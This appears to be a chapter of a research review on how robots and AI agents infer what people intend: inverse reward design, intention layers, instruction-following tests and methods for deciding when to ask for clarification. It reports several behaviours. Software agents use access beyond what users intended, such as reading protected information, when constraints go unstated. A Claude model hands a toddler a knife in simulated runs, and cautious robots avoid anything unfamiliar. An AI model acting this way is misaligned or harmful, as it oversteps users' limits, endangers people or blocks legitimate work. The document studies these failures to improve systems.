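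Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also gave the description to a language model, had it choose between pairs of imagined outcomes, and fitted the reward to its choices. This raised the insulin score to 0.84 but the traffic score only to 0.20. Choosing between concrete outcomes may often convey a trade-off more easily than writing down weights, but it isn't reliable. Nobody has yet tested this method with human judges, who would have to compare some outcomes that are physically impossible.

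### Treating the written reward as evidence

If designers will keep leaving things out, a robot could allow for that. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot treat the written reward as evidence about what its designer wants, and only for the situations he had in mind when he wrote it. For the robot with the jug, this works as follows:

1. The designer tests the robot in rooms without laptops and writes a reward that produces good behaviour there.
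2. The robot considers many candidates for the true reward. For each one, it calculates how likely the designer would be to write this particular reward if that candidate were true. It assumes that he is more likely to write a reward if the resulting behaviour in the test rooms is good by the true standard.
3. It uses Bayes' rule to turn these figures into a probability for each candidate.
4. In a new room, it picks a plan that does acceptably under all the plausible candidates.

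The probability in step 3, called the posterior, is

P(w | v, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ(v)) / Z(w)

Here v is the set of weights the designer wrote (such as −1 per second), w is a candidate for the true weights, and M is the set of test situations. φ(v) describes the robot's behaviour in those situations when it follows v, using measures such as the average number of seconds and spills, so w·φ(v) is the score of that behaviour under the candidate. P(w) is how plausible the candidate was before the robot saw v, and β is how good the robot assumes the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ) over all the rewards the designer could have written. Dividing by it keeps a candidate from becoming more probable just because it scores every behaviour highly.

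Suppose the test room has a 10-second route and a 14-second route, the designer could have written one of two rewards, one leading to each route, and β is 1. If each second really takes away 1 point, the probability that he would write the reward that leads to the short route is e⁻¹⁰ / (e⁻¹⁰ + e⁻¹⁴), or about 98%. If each second really adds 1 point, the probability is about 2%. A written reward that leads to the short route is therefore strong evidence that he wants to save time.

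It gives no evidence about laptops, because the test room has none. A candidate that sets the penalty for a spill at 0 and one that sets it at 200 both give 98%, so each remains just as plausible as before.

In the owner's living room, route A scores −10 under one of these candidates and −20 under the other, while route B scores −14 under both. A robot that compares the worst cases picks route B. If it instead averaged the scores and gave the candidate that penalises spills heavily a probability of only 20%, it would pick route A, which would average −12. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use worst-case planning because averaging is less cautious. Worst-case planning makes the robot cautious in new situations because the plausible candidates' scores differ most for things that were absent from the tests, and the plan avoids things whose scores differ.

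*Inverse Reward Design* tests its method in a grid world where a robot crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. The designer's maps contained no lava, but about 5% of the squares in the test maps were lava. The robot using this method drove into lava less often than one that took the written reward literally, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no category for lava. Both robots did worse when software first sorted every square into one of the familiar terrain types. The literal robot did worse because the software could mistake lava for the target. The other robot found it harder to work out which rewards were plausible, because the sorted categories were not a simple weighted sum of the sensor readings.

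A robot this cautious avoids everything unfamiliar, even something valuable like a pot of gold. Almost every home contains something unfamiliar, so a household robot might hesitate constantly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect robots to use their uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer. The method also requires a lot of planning just to work out the probabilities, and it can't recover the true reward unless one of the candidates is close to it. In their tests, the candidates were all simple weighted sums.

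A later paper, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, extends the idea to training by optimising a policy against a set of plausible rewards instead of the written one alone. Rewards that a robot learns from people's behaviour have a similar weakness, because they can give arbitrary values to situations outside the training data. *GIFT* (2026) tries to correct this by tying the learned reward to the person's high-level intent.

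### Keeping the purpose on record

Inverse reward design is meant to recover a purpose that the written reward left out. Other researchers want the machine to store the purpose separately, so that it remains when the local goal or plan changes.

Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework*, do this for open-ended learning robots, which set their own goals and practise skills without an assigned task, and so may spend weeks learning things their owners don't need. In their framework, a purpose holds everywhere, while a goal belongs to a particular place. "Tidy up after meals" is a purpose. The corresponding goal is a bare table in the dining room and a packed basket at a picnic. In place d, the goal is the set of observations that fulfil the purpose:

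G(d) = { o in d : f(o) ∈ P }

where P is the purpose and f translates what the robot observes into the general terms of P. Designers build in some purposes, such as keeping the battery charged, and the robot learns others from its users.

The framework splits the design problem into four questions: whether the robot's purpose matches the person's, which purpose has priority, what the purpose requires in a given place, and whether the robot has the skill to achieve it. Designers can set priorities with a strict order, which works much like a hard constraint, or with a weighted sum, which works like a reward. In one example, a robot nearly runs out of power because visiting a person by day has a priority of 10 and charging its battery has a priority of only 2. After the user lowers the priority of visiting to 5 and adds a penalty for approaching people at night, the robot charges when it needs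 to and lets the person sleep.

That example is hypothetical, and Baldassarre and colleagues report no experiments with robots. Their framework also covers only end states, so it can represent a bare table but not a requirement about how the robot moves while clearing it.

Gomez and colleagues tested their architecture, which gives a robot something like the commitment that Bratman describes in people. The robot stores a goal together with a plan, carries out each planned action as soon as it can, and keeps the goal until it has achieved it or someone withdraws it. As it works, it checks whether the rest of the plan will still achieve the goal. If not, it drops the plan, tries to explain what went wrong and makes a new plan. To keep this manageable, it considers only observations that are relevant to its current action or its goal.

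In the main experiment, a simulated robot had to bring two books to a library while people sometimes moved them. Gomez and colleagues compared their method with a planner that monitored only the effects of its current action. They ran about 800 paired trials in each of five scenarios.

| What happens | Success without the theory of intentions | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unexpected | 100% | 100% |
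| Someone has already brought the second book | 100% | 100% |
| The second book isn't where the robot expected | 72% | 100% |
| The robot comes across the second book early, in another room | 73% | 100% |
| Someone removes the first book after the robot delivers it | 0% | 100% |
| **All scenarios** | **74%** | **100%** |

The simpler planner took about three times as long when someone had already brought the second book, because it kept searching. It was faster when nothing unexpected happened, and needed less than half the planning time. In about 50 trials on each of two physical robots, removing the theory of intentions cut the success rate from 100% to about 60%.

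The 0% makes the comparison look more dramatic than it is. The simpler planner never checks a book again after delivering it, so it can't detect that the book has gone. A planner that checked its goal at the end would have caught many of these failures. The physical trials are better evidence that the approach is practical. But the robot's record contains only the goal of having both books in the library, not the reason for it. If the owner wanted them there for a reading group that has since been cancelled, the robot will keep fetching them until someone tells it to stop.

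Markaj, Höfer and Gehlhoff (2026), in *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems*, try to keep the reason too. In factories, engineers turn aims into machine settings and then discard the aims. As a result, nobody can ask the running system why it has a setting, two systems can work against each other unnoticed, and a system can keep pursuing an order that the customer has cancelled. The proposed layer sits above the machine controls and stores each intention in four parts:

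intention = ⟨goal, abstract solution, requirement, context⟩

When a robot clears a table, the goal is a table ready for dinner, and the abstract solution is to take the dishes to the kitchen. The requirements are that the drink stays, nothing breaks and the robot finishes by seven. The context is that guests are coming tonight. If they cancel, the context no longer holds, and the system has reason to drop the intention.

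In the first demonstration, a scheduling agent planned a production run from 14:00 to 16:00 that needed about 92% of the plant's peak electrical load. An energy agent's goal was to keep the load below 80% from 13:00 to 17:00. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, turned the sentences stating these two aims into the four-part form, and ordinary software found the conflict before the run began. It suggested delaying the run until 17:00 or using less power. The layer only advises, so a person or the agent responsible decides whether to accept the suggestion.

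Comparing 92 with 80 is easy once both numbers are in the same format. Turning the sentences into the right structure is harder, and if the language model misreads a sentence, the software will check the wrong intention. Markaj and colleagues suggest having an operator confirm the model's reading before anything runs, even when the software finds no conflict. The demonstration used one scenario on a simulated plant and didn't test whether the layer can detect that an intention is out of date.

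## From a spoken or written instruction to an action

Most people will tell their robot what to do in ordinary words rather than write a reward function, and software has to turn those words into movement. Engineers build that software in two main ways. In one, a language model proposes the steps and separate skills carry them out. In the other, a single neural network, called a vision-language-action model, takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements.

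### A language model with separate skills

Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, tested a system of the first kind, ARCHITECT, on a robot arm. If someone tells it to pick up a banana and put it in a frying pan, it works roughly like this:

1. A language model (Claude Opus 4.6) receives the instruction, a description of the scene, the arm's current position and a list of functions, such as ones that find an object or open the gripper.
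2. The model writes a short program that calls these functions. It passes "banana" to the function that finds things to grasp and "frying pan" to the one that finds places to put them.
3. Vision software finds both objects in the camera images and works out a grasp.
4. A motion planner computes a path that avoids collisions, and the arm follows it.
5. The program asks a vision model a yes-or-no question about the result and can try again if the answer is no.

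A person can read the program, so she can often see where it differs from what she meant. Suppose the table's owner says "clear the table, but leave my drink", and the program tells the robot to leave "glass". The vision software receives only that word, so it can't distinguish her glass from any other. If she adds "quietly", the program will omit that too unless some function has a setting for noise.

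In the tests, ARCHITECT failed most often at grasping. It also dropped objects from too high when it misjudged depth. These are errors in carrying out the steps, and they can occur even when the program matches the instruction perfectly.

### Straight from images and words to movement

A vision-language-action model can turn an instruction into movement without writing out a plan. In π0.5 (pi-0.5), a widely used model from the company Physical Intelligence, one part of the network processes the images and the instruction. A second part, the action expert, uses the result to produce the next short stretch of movement. The robot makes that movement, takes new images and repeats the process.

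The action expert uses a technique called flow matching. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *GazeVLA*, give the formula for a model of similar design. During training, software takes a recorded movement a and some random noise ε, and blends them:

x = τ × a + (1 − τ) × ε

Here τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded movement). The network receives the blend and the value of τ, along with the image, the instruction and the robot's position. It learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the movement. To control a robot, it starts with fresh noise and takes small steps in the direction it predicts, which should lead to a movement like those in its training data.

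The instruction is only one input to that prediction. If the image alone is enough to predict the recorded movement, training does little to teach the network to use the instruction.

| | Language model with skills | Vision-language-action model |
|---|---|---|
| **What goes in** | Instruction, description of the scene, list of skills | Instruction, camera images, usually the robot's position |
| **What the software computes** | A program, then object positions and a path | A short stretch of movement, starting from noise |
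| **What comes out** | Calls to skills, which move the arm | Movements of the arm and gripper |
| **Where meaning can be lost** | The program omits a condition, no skill can express it, or a search word picks out the wrong object | The image outweighs the words inside the network |

Many humanoid robots combine two models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026), one model writes a high-level plan and a vision-language-action model turns it into low-level commands. This lets the robots do longer tasks, but the instruction's meaning can be lost in either model.

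Chen and colleagues compared ARCHITECT with π0.5 over ten runs of each task. π0.5 put a block in a basket in every run, compared with 70% for ARCHITECT, and was slightly better at putting a banana on a plate. ARCHITECT closed a drawer in 90% of runs and folded a cloth in 80%, while π0.5 failed every run of both tasks.

The comparison is biased towards ARCHITECT, because an expert had corrected it in up to five practice runs of each task. When a vision-language model supplied the corrections instead, ARCHITECT's success rate fell to 40% for the drawer task, and from 80% to zero for taking a banana from under a cloth. Much of ARCHITECT's advantage therefore came from a person who could see what had gone wrong and explain it in a sentence.

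### Does the robot follow the words?

Researchers usually test a robot by giving it an instruction and checking whether it completes the task. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, instead changed the instruction and kept the scene the same. They used ten simulated scenes from the LIBERO-Object benchmark and six real ones. In each scene, the original instruction named one object, the familiar target, and the new instruction asked for a different object that the robot could see and reach.

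The tests covered two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. The world-action models learn to predict how the camera image will change as well as how to move.

| Setting | Policy | Completed the task with the requested object | Completed it with the familiar object |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulation** | π0.5 | 11.5% | 69.5% |
| | GR00T N1.7 | 0.5% | 90.9% |
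| | FastWAM | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| | LingBot-VA | 1.3% | 84.4% |
| **Real robots** | π0.5 | 5.8% | 74.2% |
| | GR00T N1.7 | 3.3% | 90.8% |

The robots mostly repeated the familiar task. Yet all four policies had succeeded in at least 98% of simulated trials with the original instructions, so anyone who saw only that figure would think they followed instructions almost perfectly.

Task success alone can't show that a policy follows its instructions, because a policy that received no words could get the same score. If a scene always comes with the same task, the policy only has to recognise the scene. A home robot that has cleared the plates from one table every evening will probably clear them when its owner says "clear the plates", but this doesn't show that it would bring her the water jug if she asked. To find out, someone has to ask for the jug while the plates are still on the table.

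The words do have some effect. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, success at the original task in LIBERO-Object fell to between 49% and 87%. The policies still often did the familiar task, even though nobody had asked for it. In LIBERO-Goal, where different tasks start from the same layout, success fell to between 4% and 12%. The policies seem to depend on the words mainly when the image doesn't reveal the task.

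Jiang and colleagues also looked inside the two vision-language-action models. A simple classifier could identify the requested object with nearly perfect accuracy from the part of the network that processes the instruction. This isn't very surprising, since that part has just received the object's name, but it rules out the network having lost the name altogether. By one measure, the instruction contributed only about 2% to 28% of the input to the movement, depending on the model and setting. In one example, the requested object changed from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, but the network's attention stayed on the tomato sauce and the robot picked that up.

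None of this establishes why the policies fail, but one plausible cause is fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a policy to particular tasks. After fine-tuning, the policies' internal representations depended more on the scene and less on the requested object. A policy trained on several tasks in each scene might do much better, and Jiang and colleagues recommend training and testing policies that way.

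### Vague, over-detailed and reworded instructions

Jiang and colleagues changed the instruction's meaning, but in July 2026 Chen and colleagues reported tests of π0.5 that mostly changed only the wording. The robot had to put an apple in a pan, and the apple started in the same place each time. They tried 15 wordings and measured the share of the task's goal conditions that the robot met.

| Instruction | Goal conditions π0.5 met |
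|---|---|
| "Put the red apple in the pan." | 100% |
| "apple on pan" | 100% |
| "Lift the apple and rest it on the pan." | 100% |
| "Take the apple and place it onto the pan." | 20% |
| "Onto the pan, place the apple." | 20% |
| "Put the apple away." | 20% |
| A long version that also specified the angle of approach, the grip and when to let go | 20% |

π0.5 met every condition with six of the wordings and only 20% of them with the other nine. Chen and colleagues conclude that it has trouble when an instruction is too vague or too detailed. This is partly right, but the pattern is more erratic than that. A rambling three-part description of the apple and the pan worked, while a single ordinary sentence of medium length didn't. A person would treat "lift" and "take" as the same request here.

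The two vague instructions, "Put the apple away" and "Move the apple", are a slightly unfair test because neither mentions the pan. A robot that put the apple in a bowl would have failed despite doing what the user said. That would have been a reasonable mistake, but when Chen and colleagues told π0.5 to put the apple away, the arm moved at random without heading for the apple.

ARCHITECT met every condition with 13 of the 15 wordings, probably because its language model turns many phrasings into much the same program. One task on one robot is weak evidence of how often rewording causes failures in general. Still, π0.5 kept picking up the familiar object when the instruction named another one, and it failed here when the instruction was reworded without changing its meaning. Its movements therefore depend on the wording but don't reliably follow the meaning.

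### Cues beyond words

People also show what they are about to do by where they look, usually just before they reach for something. Li and colleagues used this to train GazeVLA. They gathered more than 150 million video frames of people handling objects, with recordings of their hands and gaze. Given an image and an instruction, the model first predicts the point where a person doing the task would look, then generates a movement based on that point.

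In six tasks on real robots, GazeVLA's success rate was 12.1 percentage points higher than π0.5's. A version of GazeVLA trained on the same data but without gaze prediction did consistently worse than the full model. This is better evidence that gaze prediction helps, because GazeVLA and π0.5 also differ in other ways.

Li and colleagues call the predicted point the human's intention, but the robot doesn't watch its user's eyes. The point is closest to what Pacherie calls a proximal intention, since it picks out the object to act on now. It can help a robot find the right glass once the instruction has specified which one, but it can't show that the owner keeps glancing at her drink because she means to finish it.

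### What robots can now do on instruction

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces a new vision-language-action model from Google DeepMind. In a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This is good evidence that the robot can do skilled work reliably in a real workplace, but weaker evidence that it can follow instructions, because a production line repeats much the same task and a robot could do well there without relying much on what the instructions say.

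General-purpose language models can now also control robots. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), they controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, so it couldn't succeed just by repeating the movements it had practised. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

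These models make the two designs harder to tell apart, since a language model can look at the camera images and steer the arm itself. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tried both approaches with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The model succeeded in 25% of attempts at the easier of two tests when it chose among preset motions from text descriptions, and in 90% of attempts at the harder test when it steered the arm from images, at about $5 per attempt.

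In Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), language models take the top two places in an index of robot control, ahead of every dedicated robot model. On five benchmarks, the best system now succeeds at least four times out of five on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier. But robots are still slow, and most of the tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

Language models also seem to be better at following instructions than at handling objects. On the simulated benchmark RoboColiseum, four language models outscored dedicated robot policies at following instructions but did worse at complex manipulation such as opening doors and pouring, according to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. One model recognised a pot but gripped it badly, then succeeded once someone told it to hold the handles.

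A model can also understand an instruction but misunderstand the situation it is acting in. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as written descriptions and then as simulations in which the model controlled a robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions. In the simulations they often failed to understand their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often this would happen in a home. But the results show that a model's answers about a situation are a poor guide to how it will act when it controls a robot there.

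### Software agents with incomplete instructions

AI agents that work only with software don't have to grasp objects, so their results show more clearly what happens when an instruction leaves something out. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting the permissions on a directory. One version is complete, and in each of the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. For example, a request to count the lines in a file becomes a request for a suitable summary when the goal is ambiguous. When the goal is missing, the request names the file but not what to produce.

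They tested five language models with four harnesses (the software that manages a model's tools and memory) in 20,160 runs. They judged every result against the complete version of the task.

| Version | What the agent isn't told clearly | Completed the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Complete** | Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| **Goal ambiguous** | Which of several results the user wants | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
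| **Goal missing** | What to produce | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| **Context ambiguous** | Which source or object to use | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| **Context missing** | Key facts about the source or procedure | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| **Constraint ambiguous** | How far a restriction applies | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| **Constraint missing** | That there is a restriction | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

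Agents usually failed to finish when the goal or context was unclear. When only the constraints were missing, they finished as often as ever but broke rules that the user had in mind, for example by reading protected information. Judging agents only by completion would miss this harm, and judging robots only by task success has the same problem.

The zero in the last row suggests that agents will often use whatever access they have unless someone tells them not to, which matters for how users grant permission. It doesn't show that agents disobey, because Huang and colleagues gave them tools that could break rules they hadn't been told about.

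Some agents asked for clarification, but nobody answered them. Huang and colleagues used the matching complete runs to estimate how much answers would have helped. When the goal was missing, the share of runs that did everything right would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6%. When a constraint was missing, it would have risen only from zero to 3.2%, because agents rarely asked. A missing constraint is harder to notice than a missing goal, since an agent can keep working without it and see no sign of a problem.

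Agents that write research reports have the same weakness. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) first examined how three junior researchers revised their questions after unsatisfactory answers. The researchers had most often left out the scope of the question, such as a period or a population, followed by technical terms and preferences about the answer. Wen and colleagues then removed these kinds of detail from questions in three benchmarks and gave three research agents both the original and edited questions.

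Removing all three kinds of detail lowered the agents' scores by between 26% and 65%. When a question about treating bleeding after a tonsillectomy no longer mentioned the operation, the answer shifted towards bleeding in the lungs and its score halved. Missing details didn't always lower scores, and one answer about purifying biogas scored higher after the technical terms became vaguer.

The cited documents supported the agents' claims about as well as before, so checking the citations would have given a user little sign that the report answered a different question from the one she had in mind.

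Wen and colleagues also recorded whether each agent asked the user for clarification, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of noticing the gap. These are the results for the questions that had lost all three kinds of detail, as ranges across the three benchmarks:

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Didn't notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DR Tulu-8B** | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
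| **GPT-5.4 with tools** | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| **Tongyi-DR** | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

Newer agents may notice more, since two of these agents run on small models and GPT-5.4 is well behind the current GPT-6.2 Astra. Also, nobody had told the agents that a question might be incomplete.

In three of the four kinds of incomplete question, answers lost more quality when the agent stated an assumption than when it didn't notice the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that the missed gaps may have been milder and easier to fill with a plausible guess. Stating an assumption still lets the user see and correct the agent's guess, though only after she has waited for a long report.

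## Deciding when to ask the user

A machine that detects a gap in its instruction can ask about it, but every question takes some of the user's time and attention. Some wrong guesses do little harm, and others do a lot. If a robot puts the plates on the wrong shelf, its owner can move them, but she can't get back a drink it has poured away. So whether to ask depends on how much harm a wrong guess could do, as well as on how uncertain the machine is.

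### When a question is worth asking

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better someone can expect to do once they have an answer. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this idea to AI agents. An agent should ask when

(expected result after the answer) − (expected result of acting now) > cost of the question

Suppose the robot finds a half-full glass by its owner's chair and estimates an 80% chance that she has finished with it. She would lose 10 points if the robot poured away a drink she still wanted, 2 if it left a finished one on the table, and 1 if she had to answer a question.

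| The robot | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Clears the glass | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
| Leaves the glass | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 |
| Asks, then does as she says | 1 |

The machine should ask the user. If she is on the phone and a question would lose her 3 points, the machine should leave the glass where it is. If it is 95% sure that she has finished, clearing the glass has an expected loss of only 0.5 points, so it should do that without asking.

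Many agents ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed threshold, regardless of the stakes. Dong and colleagues had a language model estimate how likely each possible goal was, generate possible answers to several questions, and work out how each answer would change its choice. In one test, the agent earned 1 point for correctly guessing an animal or 10 points for correctly diagnosing a disease. Across four kinds of task, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Its main advantage is that it doesn't need retuning for each task, though someone still has to assign a number to the user's effort in answering.

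*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) uses a table of penalties to decide whether a robot should execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. The penalty is 5 points for executing an ambiguous instruction and 1 for asking about a clear one. If an instruction is clear with probability p and otherwise ambiguous, the expected penalty is 5 × (1 − p) for executing it and p for asking. The robot should therefore execute it only if p is above 5/6, or about 83%. If the instruction might be unsafe instead of ambiguous, the threshold rises to 18/19, or about 95%, because the penalty is 20 points for executing an unsafe instruction and 2 for asking about one.

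Derner fitted the method to household instructions and tested it, without further changes, on written decisions by three small language models. On new household instructions, its average penalty was 0.28 points, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives. Its penalty was significantly lower in all 18 household comparisons, but in only 9 of the 18 where the robot worked in a factory or moved around a building. It executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests. The penalties reflect the operator's preferences, though, and the results don't establish how much a question burdens a person.

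### How KnowNo sets a threshold

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, set the threshold from examples instead of costs. Their method, KnowNo, uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's confidence scores into a set of options with a guaranteed minimum chance of including the right one. If someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls, it works like this:

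1. A language model reads a description of the scene and writes four possible next steps. Software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. KnowNo keeps every option whose confidence reaches the threshold.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person for help.

The threshold comes from a calibration set, a collection of example situations for which people have already marked the right option. Each example gets a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option, so a high score means that the model did badly. Suppose the designer has nine examples, accepts a 20% error rate, and puts the scores in order:

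0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, **0.60**, 0.85

The formula for which score to use, rounding up, is

(9 + 1) × (1 − 0.20) = 8

The eighth score is 0.60, so KnowNo keeps options with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.48 and the metal bowl 0.42, both pass and the robot asks which one to use. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.90, nothing else can reach 0.40, so the robot goes ahead without asking.

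This works because a new situation's score, if it comes from the same source, is equally likely to fall in any of ten positions: below all nine example scores, between two neighbouring ones, or above them all. In eight of those positions, the score is no higher than 0.60, so the right option passes.

The model's confidence doesn't have to be accurate. If a model often gives the right option a low confidence, the threshold falls, more options pass it, and the robot asks more often. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the options labelled D and E, KnowNo still reached its target in the kitchen tasks, but it needed help in 86% of cases, up from 67%.

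With only nine examples, the 80% is an average over all the calibration sets that the designer could have collected, and an unlucky set could do worse. Ren and colleagues therefore use 400 examples and adjust the threshold. Their guarantee is that, with 99% probability over the choice of calibration set, the robot will complete at least the target share of new tasks. For a task with several steps, they calibrate on whole sequences, using the model's lowest confidence in a correct step. The guarantee depends on four assumptions:

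- The new situations are independent samples from the same distribution as the calibration examples.
- The person always gives an accurate answer.
- The text that the model reads describes all the relevant objects.
- The robot can carry out the step it chooses.

The last assumption failed in a test with a real robot in an office kitchen. The target success rate was 85%. The robot had the right plan in 87% of runs but completed the task in only 76%.

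Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo needed 10–24% less help than the methods they compared it with. In the kitchen, it asked in 67% of runs, compared with 81% for a simpler method that planned equally well. That is still a lot of questions, and when a robot arm sorted food according to a person's tastes, KnowNo asked at least once in 92% of trials. Many of those questions were useful, since the arm completed 74% of trials with help and 38% without it.

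The guarantee counts every error equally, so a robot allowed a 20% error rate could meet it even if every error was putting a metal bowl in a microwave. Derner objects that conformal guarantees ignore the consequences of the resulting actions and don't hold when the domain changes. For a household robot, the change of domain may be the bigger problem, because examples from one kitchen are not a random sample of what happens in another. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect its examples in the user's own home. But someone would have to label them before the robot could start work, and labelling 400 took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

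### Reasoning before asking

KnowNo often asks the user for help because its language model hasn't reasoned through the situation. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) adds a reasoning step before the calibration. First, a language model receives example tasks with the options that people marked as valid, and explains why those options are right. When a new instruction arrives, software finds the three most similar examples and adds their explanations to the prompt. The model then reasons about which options fit the instruction and are safe.

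After that, KnowNo's procedure can turn the model's confidence into a set of options, or the model can output its own list of valid options. Liang and colleagues tested both versions with GPT-4 Turbo on 200 kitchen tasks, many involving safety. The target for the calibrated methods was 85%.

| | KnowNo | Introspective planning, calibrated | Introspective planning, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Included the right option** | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
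| **Asked for help** | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| **Asked when the instruction was clear** | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| **Was wrong when it didn't ask** | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| **Listed exactly the valid options** | 37.5% | 58.0% | 93.0% |

The direct version asked more often than the calibrated one but never asked unnecessarily. The share of tasks in which a robot asks for help is therefore a poor measure of how well it decides when to ask. It also doesn't show whether the robot offered the right choices. If someone asks for a soda and the robot offers Coke, Sprite or an apple, it was right to ask, but including the apple shows that it hasn't understood the request.

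Reasoning mainly prevented confident mistakes. When GPT-4 Turbo listed the valid options without the retrieved explanations or calibration, it asked about only 3.8% of clear instructions. But when it didn't ask, it was wrong 36.2% of the time, about as often as KnowNo.

The direct version did better on every measure in the table except the number of requests for help, but it doesn't guarantee a particular error rate. A designer who has to promise one might still choose the calibrated version. That promise doesn't hold in a home that differs from the calibration examples, so the direct version looks like the better choice there. Another way to make calibrated planners ask less is to train the language model for it, as *CoFineLLM* (2025) does.

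### Training a model to ask

The methods so far add a decision rule to an existing model. Researchers have also begun to train models to ask questions, rewarding them based on the results of those questions.

*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a question can be informative without helping an agent choose what to do. If an agent is choosing between two flights on the same airline that land at different times, learning which airline the user prefers can't affect the choice, but learning when she has to arrive can.

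To measure what a question is worth, they take one point in a conversation and continue from it in two ways, several times each. In some runs the agent asks the question, and in the others it proceeds as it normally would, which may include asking something else. Then

value of the question = average result after asking − average result after proceeding

A small program called a controller learns to predict this value, and the same runs train the agent to use the answers. An answer helps only if the agent uses it, so a question's value changes as the agent improves, and CLEAT keeps measuring it during training. After training, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted value and asks it if that value is above zero.

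With Qwen3-4B, a small language model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings. It scored 63.7% on travel planning, compared with 50.5% for the next-best method, and was 84.0% accurate at judging whether an instruction was incomplete, compared with 77.5%. Some other gains were tiny. In telecom customer service, for example, it scored 24.9% compared with 24.2%, a smaller difference than the variation between training runs.

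The experiments also support the flight example. When information gain guided the choice of questions during training, the agent did worse in two of six settings than with no guidance. Guidance based on the value of a question beat both alternatives in all six. Even so, on one set of requests with missing information, CLEAT cleared up every missing point in only 35% of cases.

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) train a model to find out what a user left unsaid. They start with a very detailed description of a photograph, hide 1 to 15 details, and rewrite the rest as an ordinary request for an image. The model questions a simulated user who knows the full description, then writes its own description. Its reward is the share of hidden details that its description includes.

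When the model could ask one question per hidden detail, it recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% after. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered about 14% both before and after, so training had taught it to ask better questions rather than to guess better.

The model was less good at deciding when to stop asking questions. When it could choose, it usually asked too few and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. This isn't surprising, because the number of questions was fixed during training, so the model never practised stopping. Training with simulated users who ran out of patience didn't help, even when the test users were also impatient.

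M R and colleagues then tested the model with 76 people. Each person saw a target image, wrote a request for it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked.

| Average per round | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| **Questions answered** | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| **Words in the conversation** | 195 | 267 |
| **Time** | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| **Gain in similarity to the target image** | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

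Both gains are small, since the similarity measure has a maximum of 1, but the trained model's gain was almost twice as large. People answered fewer questions and finished sooner, although they read and wrote more. That is probably a good tradeoff for a household robot, since an owner busy with something else would usually prefer one long question to several interruptions.

### Questions that are easy to answer

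Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, study what a robot should ask when someone says "bring me a drink" and there are several drinks. Their system describes each object by its colour, size, shape, material, any text on it and any illustration. It then calculates how much a question about each attribute would reduce its uncertainty:

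IG(a) = H(C) − H(C | a)

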